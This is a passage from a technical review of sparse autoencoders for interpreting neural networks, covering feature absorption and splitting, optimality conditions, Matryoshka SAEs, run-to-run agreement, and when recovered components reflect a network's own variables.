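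Setting component 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other component did. After the researchers removed the S direction from component 1085, zeroing the rest of it had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the network represents and uses "starts with S" on this word, and that the SAE has absorbed it into component 1085.

To measure how common this is, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for words that the probe classifies correctly even though all the components for that letter are inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other component had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction contained some of the probe's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial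 absorption and cases where several components share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer.

Every SAE in the study showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. A later replication by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, used SAEs with about 16,000 components on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It found an average rate of 3.2%, with a range from 1.0% at an L0 of 445 to 12.7% at an L0 of 22. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) measured 49% on the same layer for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 components and an L0 of 40. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the SAEs differ in width and design and the measurements may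 differ in detail, but they vary too much for any single figure to describe how common absorption is.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes first-letter components respond to many words that start with other letters. It is unclear how far these results generalize because, as kubadvorak points out, nearly everything known about absorption comes from this one spelling task. First letters may be an extreme case, since thousands of specific words share each one.

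The study also found splitting. In one SAE on layer 0, the letter L had separate components for upper and lower case. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues consider this less of a problem than absorption, because both components are easy to find and together they cover the letter. With absorption, nothing about the main component indicates which words it misses.

### A condition every optimal dictionary must meet

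*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives splitting and absorption from a general condition on optimal dictionaries. The analysis leaves out the encoder and gives each input the code that minimizes the loss, which is the squared error plus 2λ times the L1 norm of the code. Codes must be non-negative and directions must have length 1, while the constant term b is free.

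Let zⱼ be the activation of component j, and let uⱼ be zⱼ divided by its average over all inputs. Let θ_dj be the angle between the directions of components d and j. If every component is off on some inputs, a dictionary can be locally optimal only if every component d satisfies

(1 − cos θ_d1, …, 1 − cos θ_dr) ∈ conv{(u₁, …, uᵣ) : z_d = 0}.

The right-hand side is the convex hull of the normalized codes on inputs where component d is off. So the angles between one direction and the others limit how the other components may behave in its absence. (Dorrell subtracts 1 from every entry on both sides, which leaves the negated cosines on the left.)

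For two components, d and c, the condition comes from the same exchange that made nested variables ambiguous in NMF. Subtract ε times the activation of c from that of d, and add ε times the direction of d to that of c. The reconstruction doesn't change. The activation of d falls by ε·mean(z_c) on average. The direction of c gets longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, and rescaling it to length 1 raises its activation by the same factor. The average L1 norm therefore falls by about

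ε(1 − cos θ)·mean(z_c).

The obstacle is that d would need a negative activation on inputs where c is active and d is off. To avoid this, d's activation must rise on every input by ε times the largest value of z_c among those inputs, while b cancels the effect on the reconstruction. The exchange doesn't pay if this rise is at least as large as the saving, which means

1 − cos θ ≤ max{u_c : z_d = 0}.

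Let d be "dog" and c be "labrador". The labrador component is never active while the dog component is off, so the right-hand side is 0 and cos θ must be 1, which means the two components would need identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a parent and a child with different directions, however common or rare they are.

Mutually exclusive categories can survive. Suppose component j is active on a fraction qⱼ of inputs, always at the same strength, no two components are active together, and some inputs activate none. While component k is off, the normalized code is either all zeros or has one non-zero entry, 1/qⱼ. The condition then becomes

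Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers all components except k. If the directions are perpendicular, the left side is the combined frequency of the other categories, which is less than 1. If that combined frequency is at most one half, the categories pass whatever their directions. (These are the learned directions, which approach the true ones as λ shrinks.)

Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting replaces the dog component with one component for each breed. Absorption also keeps the dog component, but only for breeds that don't have their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

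Variables that sometimes occur together can also pass. Dorrell proves a sufficient condition for separable data, in which each variable appears alone on some input, provided that some input also has none of them. It requires

Σ (1 − cos θ_kj)·mean(zⱼ)/zⱼ* ≤ 1,

where zⱼ* is the activation of component j on the input where it appears alone. For perpendicular directions and constant strengths, the sum is the average number of other active variables. The guarantee therefore covers only data with about one active variable per input, whereas SAEs on language models typically use dozens. But inputs with several active variables enlarge the convex hull, so many other data sets pass as well.

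With an L1 penalty, sparse variables meet this condition for any distinct directions, as long as whenever one variable is off, the others still cover their full range. Independent variables do this, so their directions can have any cosine similarity below 1, whereas the energy criterion allowed only a tiny overlap.

A dictionary that meets the condition may not be the best one, because the condition covers only small changes to components already in use. A better dictionary might use a spare component, for example to represent a conjunction of independent variables.

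### Where splitting ends

In Dorrell's separate test for spare components, one can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on some input is longer than λ. The L1 penalty shrinks each activation, so at the optimum the error has an inner product of exactly λ with the direction of every active component. If one component points straight from b to the input, the error has length λ and a new component can't lower the loss. If two components with perpendicular directions are active, the error is at least √2·λ long, so a new component pointing at that input lowers the loss.

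Splitting can therefore continue as the dictionary widens, until every input farther than λ from b has a component pointing straight at it. Inputs on the same ray from b share a component, and inputs within λ of b need none. As λ shrinks, b approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a 30-component dictionary on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, and only four components activated, one for each arm.

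Network activations are unlikely to lie on a small number of rays, so the ideal solution for a very wide dictionary is close to one component per input. Splitting would therefore not stop at the true variables as the dictionary widens. A trained SAE may stop splitting earlier, because a one-layer encoder can't compute every ideal code.

The same argument explains a finding by Sun and co-workers, which Dorrell discusses. SAEs trained on Gemma 2 contain pairs of components with opposite directions, each active on 10 to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappear if activations can be negative. Dorrell considers a single variable whose values all lie on one line. Only two rays leave b along that line, so the best solution never needs more than two components, however the values are distributed.

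On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If a variable is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, b equals that value and one component is enough. Otherwise, b lies between the extremes and the variable gets two opposite components. Neither component can be active on more than half of the inputs, which matches the observed maximum of 50%. Researchers who find such a pair should probably read it as one variable.

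### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 components, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On a sample of 65,024 tokens from the same source, about 3,700 components were active more than 0.5% of the time. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these components violated the condition. A search over sets of up to 100 components also found no violations, but it covered only 25 target components.

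These results agree with the theory, but the pairwise test is easy to pass. If a component is active on 0.5% of inputs, its typical activation when active is about 200 times its average over all inputs, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. One input with the labrador component on and the dog component off is therefore usually enough to pass. The test detects little besides strict nesting, and many poor dictionaries would pass it.

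English Wikipedia still produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. In English web text, one component responds to foreign phrases such as "Le Monde Diplomatique" and another to words like "as". On French Wikipedia, the foreign-phrase component is active so often that the "as" component is never active without it. In Python code, a component for stray spaces is active whenever a component for islands and beaches is. Neither pair is nested in the SAE's training data.

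Dorrell also applied the SAE, unchanged, to other layers:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 (training layer) | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance left unexplained | 77% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 25% | 138% |
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Dorrell proposes the condition as a quick check on whether a dictionary fits new data. In this experiment, the ordinary reconstruction error is the more sensitive check. It rises at layers 7 and 9, where no pair violates the condition, and is by far the highest at layer 10, which has only three violations. The violating pairs are more useful for identifying which components have changed behaviour.

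An optimal dictionary can't contain nested components, so their absence from a sparse autoencoder isn't evidence that the network lacks nested variables.

### The ideal objective and the trained SAE

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) also examines which failures would remain with unlimited data and no encoder or training problems. It finds that merging and splitting follow from the reconstruction objective itself. Absorption and seed-dependent solutions arise when components are selected one after another, because each selection changes what is left to reconstruct. Dorrell's result suggests that selecting all components together wouldn't prevent absorption, because nested components would still be unstable.

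The paper also concludes that recovering a variable's direction doesn't guarantee recovering when it is active, or vice versa, except under special conditions, such as when a single variable dominates each relevant event. Full absorption shows both failures. The dog component is inactive on labradors, yet a benchmark that compares only directions would give it a perfect score because its direction is exactly right. The labrador component is active on exactly the right inputs, but its direction is half "dog".

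In Plascencia's experiments, SAEs trained on nested variables never merged them reliably, although they should have if the objective alone determined the outcome. At the one penalty where Plascencia varied the amount of nesting, the amount had little effect on how well the components matched the true directions. Splitting, which Plascencia defines as two components that both closely match one variable, appeared only in the 512-component dictionary, in 5 of 20 runs.

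Absorption was clear in the four-variable experiment, where the SAE could recover every variable when they weren't nested. Plascencia's SAEs failed even on independent variables, so they had no good "dog" component for absorption to damage. The first-letter study shows that recognizable absorption occurs in language models, but a theory of optimal dictionaries can't predict how often.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

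Several remedies are meant to keep general components intact. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. It reconstructs the input from only its first m₁ components, then from only its first m₂, and so on, using the same activations each time. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of these reconstructions, plus a standard auxiliary term.

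Suppose "dog" is in the smallest dictionary and "labrador" is only in a larger one. On a labrador, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the dog component is active, because it misses only l, the labrador-specific part. If the dog component is silent, the error is 2. Absorption now increases the smallest dictionary's error, so training tends to keep the dog component active.

Bussmann and colleagues first compared standard and Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with a tree of nested variables in 20 dimensions. The standard SAE's parent components were inactive when their children were active, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent components stayed active and came close to the true directions. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 components had one for female words. With 1,000 components, the corresponding component did not respond to "Lily", which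 had its own component. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 components had both a general component for female words and one for "Lily".

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 components. These are the results with 40 active components on average:

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 49% | 5% |
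| Components needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, but took about 50% longer to train. Absorption fell a lot for such a small loss of accuracy, which makes this a convincing remedy.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the usual SAE encoder with matching pursuit, which picks one component, subtracts its contribution and then looks for the next in what remains. According to Plascencia, it captures hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs miss in synthetic data. *C2R* instead adds a penalty that encourages an SAE to use each component consistently across the inputs in a batch.

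None of this makes the decomposition identifiable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful components across runs or sparsity levels. Training with fixed dictionary sizes also doesn't prevent absorption between a parent and child that first appear in the same dictionary, because every reconstruction includes either both or neither.

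The small dictionaries may also introduce feature hedging. Dorrell derives a second condition, for variables that a dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a component for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal dog direction must tilt towards the labrador direction, even when the true directions are perpendicular. The smallest dictionary on Gemma is in the range of widths where earlier experiments on the same model found the most hedging. The larger dictionaries counteract this tilt because they have room for a labrador component, but the Matryoshka loss is a compromise between the small and large dictionaries. The most general components could therefore be active on the right inputs but have slightly wrong directions, and the absorption rate doesn't measure this error.

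## Whether runs, widths and datasets agree on the components

Since a language model's true latent variables are unknown, researchers compare the components of different SAEs. If the activations and the training method determine a single set of components, a second run from different random starting weights should find the same set. When two runs disagree, at least one has missed something.

Agreement proves much less, because runs can agree on the wrong components. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. It has an exact solution, so it gives the same directions every time, but those directions usually mix several variables. SAEs can also repeat a mistake. In the two-dimensional network of Anders and colleagues, run after run found "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle". Runs can also agree because they had the same starting point.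 *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weak evidence.

### Matching components

Two SAEs list their components in different orders, so researchers first have to pair them up. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity. The simplest method pairs each component with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which allows several components to share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn this pairing into a score for two dictionaries A and A′ of width r:

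PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/r) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|.

The score is 1 if the dictionaries are the same up to order, scale and sign. Other researchers count the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the average is 0.8 and all of them pass. If 60% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but only 60% pass. The pairing method matters less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that nearest-neighbour and one-to-one pairing matched almost the same set of components.

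The 0.7 threshold is far above what chance would produce in hundreds of dimensions, but two runs can still count as agreeing on a component when one has found a variable and the other a conjunction that includes it. If "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions of equal length, and "red triangle" is their sum, the cosine similarity between "red" and "red triangle" is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

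Researchers can also compare when components are active by correlating their activations over the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues pair components by direction, then measure how much the two sets of active components overlap on each input. This is useful because, as they proved, the same dictionary can have different codes.

### Agreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 components on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They counted a component as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction both paired it with the same component in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of components were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 components on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

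More runs helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the components in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared components were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active, but the component paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore seems to miss real patterns.

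Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of components had a match in another SAE of the same width. Those SAEs were mostly narrower, and Leask and colleagues trained theirs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary widens and is higher for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

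Gerasimov and colleagues compared training methods on one layer of GPT-2, using 16,384 components each time. For each component, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a match. Their main experiment used 96 runs of a TopK SAE, and the average component reappeared in about 75% of other runs. The table also includes JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each component.

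| Type of SAE | Active components per input | Variance explained | Components in at least 95% of other runs | Components in at most 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

Choosing an SAE by the fourth column alone would be a mistake, because the settings that improve agreement may well make the components less accurate for either type of SAE. The L1 SAEs agree best, but the L1 penalty also rewards conjunctions and absorption. Among TopK SAEs, agreement improves as k falls, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting k too low makes components mix correlated variables.

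Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of components that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8%.

These unstable components matter less individually. Removing four times as many unstable components as stable ones did less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. But the unstable components aren't just noise, because their directions lie mostly in a smaller subspace that is nearly the same in every run. Each run seems to divide this subspace into directions differently.

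Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on synthetic data with 100 latent variables in 32 dimensions, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but components for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The earlier theory would predict this, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark of the dictionary is therefore at most 3, and uniqueness with eight active variables requires a spark above 16. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this may not explain every unstable component in a real model.

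When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable components fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the components could still score highly. Measuring agreement can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in interpretability scores.

### Agreement between widths

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, which are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They compared eight L1 SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304 on GPT-2 Small.

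To test completeness, they inserted components from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. Inserting a component tended to reduce the reconstruction error if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every component in the smaller SAE, evidently because the smaller SAE had missed something. One such component, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had a similarity of about 0.3 with its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 components in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below the threshold, and adding all of them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Adding components above the threshold usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. These components worked better as replacements for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

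To test whether the components were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 components and used about four of them to describe each direction. A component for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a component's parts, a language model picked the right component out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

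The stitching results are good evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE results are harder to interpret. The Einstein component might be a conjunction that the SAE learned because it makes the codes sparser. Or the network might have a variable for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany, much as the directions for weekdays share a core set of neurons. The meta-SAE would decompose the Einstein direction in either case. It also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained.

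### Attempts to make runs agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency, and that TopK SAEs can achieve it. Their theoretical argument applies a spark-based uniqueness theorem, similar to Hillar and Sommer's, to TopK SAEs. The theorem requires zero error, which SAEs don't reach on language models, so it explains why agreement is possible more than why it should happen.

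Their first experiment used 16 latent variables in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true directions, and the standard SAE scored 0.63. During training, agreement between runs and agreement with the true directions rose together and ended at similar values. But eight dimensions is very few for such a test. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE did hardly better than chance. Agreement between runs also tracked agreement with the true directions in a setting where the SAE had the correct width and k, which is where runs are least likely to agree on something false.

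Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because PW-MCC is an average, the 42% is a share above a threshold, and the SAEs differ.

*Archetypal SAEs*, from Fel and co-workers, constrain each direction to lie in the convex hull of the data. According to Nelson and colleagues, this makes the directions more consistent between runs. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what the dictionary can represent. For instance, in the earlier example of the nested variables "dog" (direction d) and "labrador" (direction l), the data contain d and d + l but never l alone, so every point in their convex hull contains at least as much of d as of l. Without a constant term, an archetypal SAE couldn't represent the labrador direction on its own, even if it found the same directions in every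 run.

Another option is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the components of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 components most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The training also made some components less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

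Nelson and colleagues tried to fix the causes of disagreement by making three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. The first two, described earlier, were allowing activations of either sign and adding a penalty based on their approximate isometry measure. The third was a multistep encoder, which refines each code five times instead of computing it in one step.

They tested each version on synthetic data with 4,096 variables, on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions, followed by the average overlap of active components (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

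| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| Either sign | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| Either sign, with penalty | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| Either sign, with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

With 40 components active per input, an overlap of 0.40 means two runs share about 23 of them. Allowing negative activations raises the shared number to about 31 on Pythia. The synthetic comparison exaggerates the benefit because the variables' true strengths there can be positive or negative. An ordinary TopK SAE would need 8,192 components to represent 4,096 such variables, but it had only 4,096 components.

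The multistep encoder (last row) reconstructs best on all three data sets. Its runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, but on the two real networks they agree less than those of any other version. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining barrier is optimization, because training runs get stuck in different places. Another explanation fits at least as well. The synthetic data really are sparse and linear, so reducing the error leads every run to the same answer. If real activations are only roughly sparse and linear, a more powerful encoder may find more ways to fit them.

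### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs could disagree even if a true set of latent variables exists, because their dictionaries may be too small. If a network has far more variables than an SAE has components, the SAE should find the most common variables and handle the rest arbitrarily.

Their Theorem 2, the *recovery principle*, is the approximate result described earlier. In symbols, if pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the i-th most common variable is active, and T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + … + p_M, the theorem covers every variable with

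pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

The constant C depends on the required accuracy η, but not on m or M. A variable is recovered if one learned direction has a cosine similarity above η with the true direction, and thresholding the activation of one component detects the variable with an F1 score above η.

The proof begins with a dictionary made of the m most common true directions. Only rarer variables contribute to its error, which is therefore at most K · T(m), where K is the number of active variables per input. The learned dictionary's error is also small, because it is within a constant factor of the best possible. If variable i is common enough, the learned dictionary must therefore accurately reconstruct most combinations of active variables that include i. For each such combination, the isometry condition prevents the code from switching between sets of components for similar inputs, so one set of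 K learned directions must span nearly the same subspace as the true ones. The subspaces of all the combinations that include variable i intersect in a single line, which is the true direction of i, and one learned direction must lie close to it.

Theorem 3 extends this to nested variables. It assumes families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. An SAE of width m then recovers the activations of all three if the parent's frequency is at least C · T(⌊m/3⌋), where T now sums the frequencies of the remaining families. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the SAE recovers their directions, because the exchange that made nested variables ambiguous in NMF also works in reverse. Subtracting some of the parent's direction from the child's, and raising the parent's activation to compensate, changes the child's direction but not when either component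 is active. The original exchange, absorption, subtracts some of the child's activation from the parent's. Theorem 3 rules this out by assuming that the child's activation is sometimes much larger than the parent's, so the subtraction would make the parent's activation negative. If the parent's activation is always at least as large as the child's, as when every labrador is at least as much a dog as it is a labrador, the assumption fails and the theorem no longer rules out absorption.

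Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from these theorems. Many components of a small SAE should persist in every larger one. SAEs trained on different datasets should share the components that are common in both datasets. Large enough SAEs should contain both parents and children, even if smaller ones have lost the parents.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072. They set k to 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths above that up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest widths.

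A direction counts as persistent if it has a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The second column gives the agreement between two Gemini runs that differ only in their seed.

| Width | Matched in a second Gemini run | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of directions at a width of 4,096 persist through five doublings of the dictionary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that components keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Measured by activation, 60% of Gemini's components and 66% of Nemotron's persist. At 32,768, a Gemini direction is nearly as likely to appear in both larger SAEs as in a second run of the same size, so much of the loss at that width may come from the seed rather than the width. At widths of 16,384 and above, common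 components were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

The theorem doesn't predict a figure of 70%, however. If frequencies fall as 1/i², its √m guarantee covers at most 64 variables at this width. But in simulations with 4,096 variables in 512 dimensions and eight active at a time, 94 to 96% of components persisted by activation when k was correct.

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 components on five data sets, including Wikipedia-based texts. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across data sets, though one data set contains the other four, which makes some comparisons easier. For PCA, at most 15% of directions matched, and typically about 1%. Changing the data set is a better test than changing the seed, because PCA directions would match perfectly across seeds. Even so, two variables that usually occur together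 in all five data sets could produce the same conjunction every time.

Agreement between the two embedding models was weaker. Of the 131,072 components in each model's largest SAE, about 11,000 (8%) matched by activation at a correlation of 0.7.

They tested the third prediction on labelled hierarchies of words by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species from kingdom to genus. They chose the best single component for each category on one part of the data and scored it on the rest. At every level, average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

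A parent can disappear and return, as happens with words that start with "a". For each prefix, the table gives the share of words that the best "a" component in the Gemini SAEs detects.

| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the SAE has separate components for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general component misses most of those words. At 131,072, it has both the general and the specific components.

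### Small dictionaries as mixtures

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with a *molecular model*. They call the true variables atoms and a small SAE's directions molecules, which combine several atoms. Suppose a network has the variables "pet", "cat" and "dog", each with a strength of 1 and a direction perpendicular to the other two.

- With one component for the whole family, the best direction is a mixture, (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6. It is active on every pet.
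- With two components, the best directions are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. Neither is active on both cats and dogs, so "pet" has disappeared.
- With three components, the SAE can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

The model also explains components with several loosely related meanings. One direction in the 4,096-wide Gemini SAE responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Peng and colleagues reconstructed it from 17 directions of the largest SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The biggest contributions came from separate components for the word "transform", the films, change in general and electrical transformers. Seventeen directions chosen in the same way from an equally large set of random directions would be expected to explain only about a tenth of such a vector, so this match isn't a coincidence.

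The 17 directions may not be atoms, because Peng and colleagues use the largest SAE as a stand-in for the true variables, and a still larger one might split its components again. The pet example also leaves out why a third component would help. The two-component dictionary already reconstructs cats and dogs exactly, with one active component instead of two. A separate "pet" component reduces the error only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently, as Theorem 3 assumes.

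### Does splitting end?

Dorrell's analysis implies that an ideal L1 dictionary keeps splitting features as it widens and never contains both a parent feature and its child. Peng and colleagues expect splitting to end and parent features to reappear. Both can be right because they analyse different objectives.

As with conjunctions, an L1 penalty favors merging even when strengths vary freely, but a large enough fixed k doesn't. A labrador might have strength s along the "dog" direction d and a smaller strength t along the "labrador" direction l. Adding the merged direction (d + l)/√2 to the dictionary lowers the code's L1 norm from s + t to about s + 0.41t, but the code still has two active components. Peng and colleagues' theorems also exclude a dictionary with all three directions, because the three are linearly dependent and violate the isometry condition. Their SAE training doesn't enforce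 that condition, though, so a wide TopK SAE could still learn merged directions that the theorems don't cover.

A fixed k still encourages merging when it is too small, and the experiments on splitting allow very different numbers of active components. In the L1 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, the dictionary grew 128-fold, but the average number of active components rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues increased k from 32 to 128. They suggest that the large L1 SAEs in which Anthropic's researchers found clusters of related components were also too sparse.

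Their results support the idea that sparsity matters more than width. When they set k to 128 for the smaller dictionaries as well, the "a" component was no longer lost. In the main experiment, k rose along with width, so it is risky to credit width for the parent's return. They didn't train any L1 SAEs, so their experiments don't test Dorrell's claim.

Raising k to 128 kept the parent component intact but made dictionaries of different widths agree less. The share of persistent directions fell in five of six comparisons, and for the 4,096-wide Gemini SAE it fell from 72.6% to 58.7%.

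## Whether the recovered components are the network's own variables

Even a component that every training run finds may not be one the network computes with. A decomposition can reveal the network's own variables only if training has put the variables that generated the data into the activations in linear form, because a linear method can't find them otherwise. The later layers must also use the components that the decomposition finds.

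### Why labels can make a representation linear

Independent component analysis works on linear mixtures, but when the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the original variables. For example, if two independent variables have standard normal distributions, each pair of values can be plotted as a point and rotated around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The new coordinates are a nonlinear mixture of the old ones, but they are also independent and normally distributed, so a test of independence cannot show which pair generated the data. In *Complete or Sparse*, Junze Zhou and David Klindt trace this problem to a 1999 paper by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen. Recovering the original variables therefore requires a further assumption, such as one about how they change over time.

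Zhou and Klindt use labels instead. In their model, r latent variables s produce an input through an invertible nonlinear function. A network turns the input into d activations h(s), and a final linear layer turns those into class probabilities. The key assumption is that the true log odds between any two classes y and y′ are linear in the latent variables, with a vector w for each class. If the network also has a vector u for each class in its final layer, a perfectly trained network satisfies

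(u_y − u_y′)·h(s) = (w_y − w_y′)·s

for every pair of classes. The left side is a linear readout of the activations, and the right side is a linear function of the latent variables. With enough different readouts, the activations themselves must be linear in s. More precisely, let q be the number of independent combinations of the latent variables that affect the labels. If d is at least q, every optimal network has h(s) = As plus a term that the final layer ignores.

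The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about log odds. If the log odds depended linearly on the logarithm of an object's size, the network would represent log size linearly and size itself nonlinearly. The theorem identifies the variables that make the labels simple, which may not be the ones that generated the data. It also applies only to the layer just before the output, while researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

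If the number of activations, d, is smaller than the number of latent variables, q, the best network is generally nonlinear. A linear map into too few dimensions sends some changes in the latent variables to zero, so those changes can't affect the predictions. A nonlinear map can do better. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight latent variables, 64 classes and between 2 and 10 activations. For three distributions of the latent variables, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever there were fewer than eight activations. With eight or more, both were almost perfect.

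The proof covers less than the experiment. It requires the linear encoder to map some point in the interior of the permitted region of latent variables to zero. Zhou and Klindt state that almost any encoder meets this requirement when the latent variables are positive, but a random encoder with eight variables and seven activations meets it with a probability of only 1 in 128. Such an encoder maps a single line to zero, and that line passes through the all-positive region only if its eight coordinates share a sign. The theorem also excludes latent variables that are mostly exactly zero, because they fill no region of the full space. Superposition relies on such variables, so the theorem doesn't show that superposition must distort them.

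### From linear mixtures to single variables

A linear representation still leaves the latent variables mixed by an unknown matrix. Zhou and Klindt give two ways to remove the mixing.

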